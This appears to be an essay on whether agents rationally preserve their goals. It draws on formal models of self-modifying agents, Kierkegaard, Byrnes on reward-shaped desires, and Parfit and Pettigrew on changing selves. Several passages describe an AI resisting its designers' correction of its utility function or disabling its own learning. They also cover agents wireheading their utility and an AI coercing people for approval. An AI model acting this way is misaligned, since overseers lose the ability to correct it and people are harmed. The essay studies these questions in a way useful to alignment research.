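Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it still has. Once the woman stops caring about animals, finding homes for them is no longer her goal, so she is not neglecting it. This fits the means-end requirement, which people can satisfy by giving up the end. The argument seems right about a sudden change of heart, but less so about the pill. If she swallows it on Monday and it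 takes effect on Tuesday, then on Monday she still wants to help the animals and knowingly does something that will stop her from helping them.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Hibbard turned the argument into a proof. In his model, an agent follows a policy, which chooses both its next action and the policy it will follow afterwards. The value of a policy π is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′).

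Here h is what has happened so far, u is the agent's utility function, a′ is the action π specifies, and π′ is the policy π specifies for the next step. As in the canteen example, γ makes later utility count for less. When the agent can't predict what it will observe after acting, it averages over the possibilities.

If the agent's policy is the best one by this measure, the agent never gains by switching to another. Another policy could do strictly better only by making a better choice in some later situation, and the original policy already makes the best choice in every situation. Hibbard assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict gain. He defends the second assumption by asking why an agent would bother to rewrite itself for no improvement.

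The result depends on how the agent evaluates its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that types its moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward, between 0 and 1, that it receives after each move. It then discovers a bug that lets it type a command to set its utility permanently to 1, however badly it plays.

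Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future as if rewriting itself would not affect its behaviour. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts what it would do after rewriting itself.

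Suppose the program earns an average reward of 0.5 per move when it tries to win and 0.1 when it doesn't care. If each reward counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, a steady reward adds up to ten times its size. Counting from the first move after the change, the agents would calculate as follows.

| Agent | Value of leaving its utility function alone | Value of setting its utility to 1 |
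|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, because 10 is the highest total any agent could get. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command by accident or damage itself in some other way. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its utility function alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that any policy a realistic agent switches to will choose as well as the original one, judged by the agent's original utility function. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. This result is stronger than Hibbard's, which shows only that at least one of the best policies never rewrites itself. Hibbard's result holds even for the ignorant agent, which could just as well have chosen a policy that does rewrite itself.

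The proof assumes that the agent initially chooses perfectly, that it knows exactly how each action would change it, and that utility depends on what happens in the world and not on whether the agent has rewritten itself. The proof also does not rule out an agent tampering with the rewards it receives, as agents do with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) drops the assumption of perfect choice. It finds that when an agent optimises imperfectly, rewriting itself can make its behaviour exponentially worse by the original standard, whereas incomplete knowledge alone does not. Since nobody chooses perfectly, people who want to keep their values can't assume that sound reasoning at each step will preserve them.

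Protecting one's values from change also preserves any mistakes in them. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned, the agent may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. A two-year-old who fixed his love of his blanket for life would similarly prevent his values from maturing.

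### Enjoying the new values

If the woman from the shelter took the pill, she would go to the opera, love it and be grateful that she had taken it. Should her later pleasure and gratitude count in favour of taking it?

A hedonistic agent counts only how good she will think her new life is, because it judges her evenings at the opera by the values she will have then. A realistic agent needs to know her new values only to predict what she will do, and doesn't count how good she will think her new life is. If it did, the chess program would have to count its future delight at losing every game.

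A realistic agent can still value pleasure. If the woman already values her own enjoyment, she counts the operas at what they are worth to her now. Suppose she values each animal's new home at 1 and an enjoyable evening at 0.1, and the pill would give her 1,000 enjoyable evenings. By her present values, the pill is worth 100 and the 500 animals are worth 500, so she should refuse. Once she has taken it, she will value each evening at 10, for a total of 10,000. The hedonistic agent uses this larger figure and so would take the pill.

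For the same reason, the realistic agent's answer is not selfless or high-minded. By his present values, a man who cares only about his own pleasure, and who would enjoy opera more than anything he enjoys now, should take the pill.

### When the ride is all that Bob values

Now suppose that the dinosaur ride is the only thing Bob values, he is certain that it is impossible, and a pill would make him want ice cream instead. If he doesn't take the pill, he will never have the ride, so the outcome scores 0 by his present values. If he takes it, he will eat a lot of ice cream and enjoy it, but he will still never have the ride, so that outcome also scores 0 by his present values.

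The preservation argument gives this Bob no reason to keep his value. Its third step fails because a future self who wants ice cream would serve his present value no worse than one who wants the ride, since neither would serve it at all. Under Hibbard's rule, he would refuse the pill because he gains nothing by taking it. But the rule assumes that changing takes effort and that the effort matters, which it doesn't to someone who cares only about the ride. Everitt and colleagues let an agent break such ties either way, and their theorem doesn't favour wanting the ride over wanting ice cream.

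That is a real concession to the challenge. If everything a person wanted were like this, he would have no reason of this kind either to keep his present goals or to adopt new ones. But it takes very little to break the tie, as the following examples show, with each score based on Bob's present values.

| What Bob values now | Keeping the ride | Swapping it for ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ride, which he is certain is impossible | 0 | 0 |
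| Only the ride, which he thinks has a tiny chance | 0.0001 | 0 |
| The ride and his own enjoyment | 0 | 5 |
| The ride and being someone who wants it | 2 | 0 |

In the second case, Bob thinks the chance that someone will build a time machine in his lifetime is one in ten million. If one is built and he still wants the ride, he will take it, and it is worth 1,000 to him. If he has taken the pill, he will stay in the café. Keeping the desire is therefore worth 0.0001 in expectation. So small a value would rarely decide a choice for someone with other interests, but here no other consideration competes with it.

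Bob's other values can give him reason to take the pill or to refuse it. In the third case, he cares about enjoying himself, and the ice cream would bring him 5 units of enjoyment that he can't get now because he doesn't like it, so he should take the pill. If he cared instead about his sister, and a craving for ice cream would make him forget to visit her, he should refuse the pill. Neither answer depends on whether the ride is more worth wanting than ice cream.

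### The knight of infinite resignation

In the last case Bob values the desire itself, as a figure in Søren Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling* (1843) does. A young man loves a princess, and his whole life is bound up with this love, but he can never be with her. Sensible people tell him that the love is foolish and that a rich brewer's widow would be just as good a match. He first makes sure that the love really is impossible. Then he gives up all hope of the princess but keeps the love, and finds peace in this. Kierkegaard calls him a knight of infinite resignation. (Another figure, the knight of faith, also gives up the princess, but believes that he will have her all the same.)

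The widow plays the same role in the young man's case as ice cream does in Bob's. The young man turns her down partly because he wants to remain himself. Kierkegaard writes that the young man cannot forget what his whole life was about and still be the same person, and that only lower natures forget themselves and become something new, as a butterfly forgets that it was a caterpillar.

This gives the knight a reason to keep his love that doesn't depend on any chance of success. He can't have the princess, but he can remain someone who loves her simply by not changing. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover him, because it assumes that utility doesn't depend on whether the agent has changed itself. Everitt and colleagues mention that designers could stop an agent from rewriting itself by making its utility function penalise doing so, and they show that this penalty is usually unnecessary.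 But it can determine whether someone changes himself when he knows that his only other value is out of reach.

But it is doubtful whether the knight has kept the value he started with. Once he is resigned, he no longer needs to see the princess, and nothing she does can disturb him, even if she marries someone else. A man who loves a woman usually cares what happens to her. The knight may have come to value his own loving more than the princess, in which case he too has exchanged an impossible desire for one he can satisfy. Bob could make the same exchange by becoming proud of his longing and losing interest in dinosaurs. To avoid it, he would have to value his longing and still value the ride as much as before.

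People can also value a desire for bad reasons. A man might cling to a grudge because he has had it for forty years and wouldn't feel like himself without it. His present values give him a reason to keep it, but other people needn't think the reason is a good one.

### Desires that reward rewrites

Most changes of value happen without a pill, and Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems, describes how they could happen gradually through learning. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he imagines a planner and a demon that edits the planner's desires. The planner has a picture of the world and plans how to get what it wants. The demon adjusts each desire towards the reward that followed, much like a learning program's update rule, without understanding the world or what the desires are about. Byrnes thinks human brains work roughly this way.

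On this picture, reward shapes what the planner wants, but the planner usually doesn't want reward itself. A child learns that candy is delicious and comes to want candy. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain accompany the pleasure. She doesn't start to crave the signals, because candy already predicts the reward, so there is no surprise to change what she wants. Byrnes thinks almost everyone wants to feel good to some extent, but hardly anyone wants only that. So Bob can want a dinosaur rather than the feeling of riding one, even if feelings first drew him to dinosaurs.

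A planner that knows about the demon may try to stop it. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted. He imagines a man, years into a campaign to prevent nuclear war, who turns down a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man may well believe he would enjoy the drug, but he refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed, as the preservation argument predicts.

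People don't resist every such change. Byrnes prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if that preference reversed, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. The preservation argument can explain the difference. He presumably wants chocolate because he enjoys it, and if his tastes changed he would enjoy strawberry just as much, so he would lose nothing he now values. He doesn't love his children for the sake of enjoyment, and if he stopped loving them, they would lose a father who looked after them.

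In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes writes that people are often happy to see their desires change over the decades and think of this as growing wiser. He allows that a cynic might call this rationalisation, since people have no choice about the change. But he takes their attitude as evidence that even an intelligent, ambitious agent need not protect all its desires.

The same essay discusses how much reward should be allowed to change an agent's desires. If reward never stops changing them, the desires match the reward more and more closely, including its faults. An AI that gets reward from people's approval might learn to force them to approve by kidnapping their families. Similarly, a man who finds nursing his dying father miserable might stop wanting to be there.

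Stopping the editing early causes different problems. The desires an agent ends up with depend on when the editing stops. If Bob had fixed his desires at two, he would have kept the blanket. At nine he might have kept the dinosaurs, and at thirty his friends. Byrnes considers this a minor problem and worries more that desires depend on concepts that change as an agent learns. An AI that wants "human flourishing" may meet a situation that fits some of what it associates with the phrase and conflicts with the rest. A person would keep thinking about it and consult her feelings. Byrnes doubts that an AI without human feelings would settle the question as we would.

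Byrnes offers no general solution, but he thinks people avoid some of both dangers because reward changes certain desires only in certain circumstances. Suppose a supernatural being offers you a cup of bubble tea to give your spouse if you press a button that destroys a distant planet full of happy aliens, and nobody will ever find out. Most people would refuse, though no alien has ever rewarded their compassion. Byrnes suggests that we learn compassion from people who are physically present and that the learning pauses when nobody is there, so we don't unlearn it each time we could harm an absent stranger and get away with it. This is a hypothesis about the brain, and his evidence is indirect. If it is right, some of our concern for others lasts because reward is not always correcting it.

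### Whose values count

The preservation argument gives no weight to the values of the person who will exist after the change. An example in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* lends this some support. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel that the man she made the promise to is gone, and that the middle-aged man can't release her from it.

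Nobody would think a similar promise bound a mother to let her son keep his blanket for ever. One difference is that the nobleman, unlike the boy, understood what he was choosing. Another is that the peasants needed the land, and their need didn't depend on what he valued at any age. If he had bound himself to spend his fortune on hats, his wife would have had much less reason to hold him to it.

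Parfit also describes a man who for years wanted to be a poet and no longer does. His past desire hardly seems to give him a reason to write poems now. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew gives the similar case of Blandine, who long wanted to be a musician but has lost all interest and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Most people would advise her to accept the university's offer. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew objects to a theory on which people should choose the plan they like best and then follow it to the letter. If the plan covered someone's whole life, she could never act on a new preference, and he sees no reason to give "the dead hand of the past" so much control.

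Yet people sensibly bind themselves against temptation. At one o'clock Pettigrew would like to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. He would rather not log on at all than waste half an hour. An app that logs him off after five minutes solves the problem, and few would say that it wrongs him at five past one, when he wants to stay. But the preference it overrides will be gone within the hour, while the nobleman's new values may last for the rest of his life.

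Pettigrew's main example is his own decision about whether to adopt a child, which he has struggled with for more than ten years. He values time with friends and voluntary work more than being a parent, but expects that adopting would reverse this. One suggestion is that his underlying preferences wouldn't change. A woman who loves rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety, for example, may want physical pleasure throughout. But Pettigrew can't find anything he wants now that would explain both his present preference about parenthood and the one he expects to have. Another suggestion is to ask which preferences he would prefer to have. But his answer would probably change too if he adopted, since parents are usually glad to care about their children as they do.

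His own proposal is to treat a person as a group of selves who exist at different times and take a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose his present self values life as a parent at 4 and life without children at 8. If he adopted a child, his later self would value life as a parent at 10; if he didn't, his later self would still value life without children at 8. With equal weights, adopting scores (4 + 10)/2, or 7, and not adopting scores 8, so he should not adopt. Adopting scores higher only if the later self has more than two thirds of the weight. At three quarters, for example, it scores 8.5, so he should adopt.

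The realistic and hedonistic agents are roughly the two extremes of this scheme, since the realistic agent gives all the weight to its present self and the hedonistic agent gives it all to its future self. Pettigrew's approach allows for everything in between, but someone still has to choose the weights, and some cases suggest that later approval shouldn't always count for much. In one case, Deborah has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty, but there is no such risk if she waits three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she had that child and not another. It is still hard to believe that her future gladness is a good reason not to wait.

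Averaging also breaks Bob's tie. If he cares only about the ride and keeps that value, his present and later selves both score his life at 0. If he takes the pill, his present self still scores it at 0, but his later self scores the ice cream at 5. Averaging therefore favours the pill if it gives the later self any weight. By this measure, a pill that made him value ice cream at 50, or find everything wonderful, as the chess program did, would be even better. To prevent this, Pettigrew needs a way to compare how strongly different selves value things. He discusses several, including one that puts every self's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. But a self who easily gets what he values most would still score 1 nearly all the time.

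If Bob also has friends, whom he values at 15, he should refuse a pill that would make him care only about ice cream. Keeping his values scores 15 for both his present and later selves, while taking the pill scores 0 for his present self and 5 for his later one. If both selves count equally, he should take a pill that replaces only his desire for the ride with a desire for ice cream. His present self would score that life at 15, for his friends, and his later self would score it at 20, for his friends and the ice cream. The average is 17.5, compared with 15 for keeping his desire for the ride. But if he values his longing as the knight does, say at 8, keeping it scores 23 for both selves, and he should refuse that pill too.
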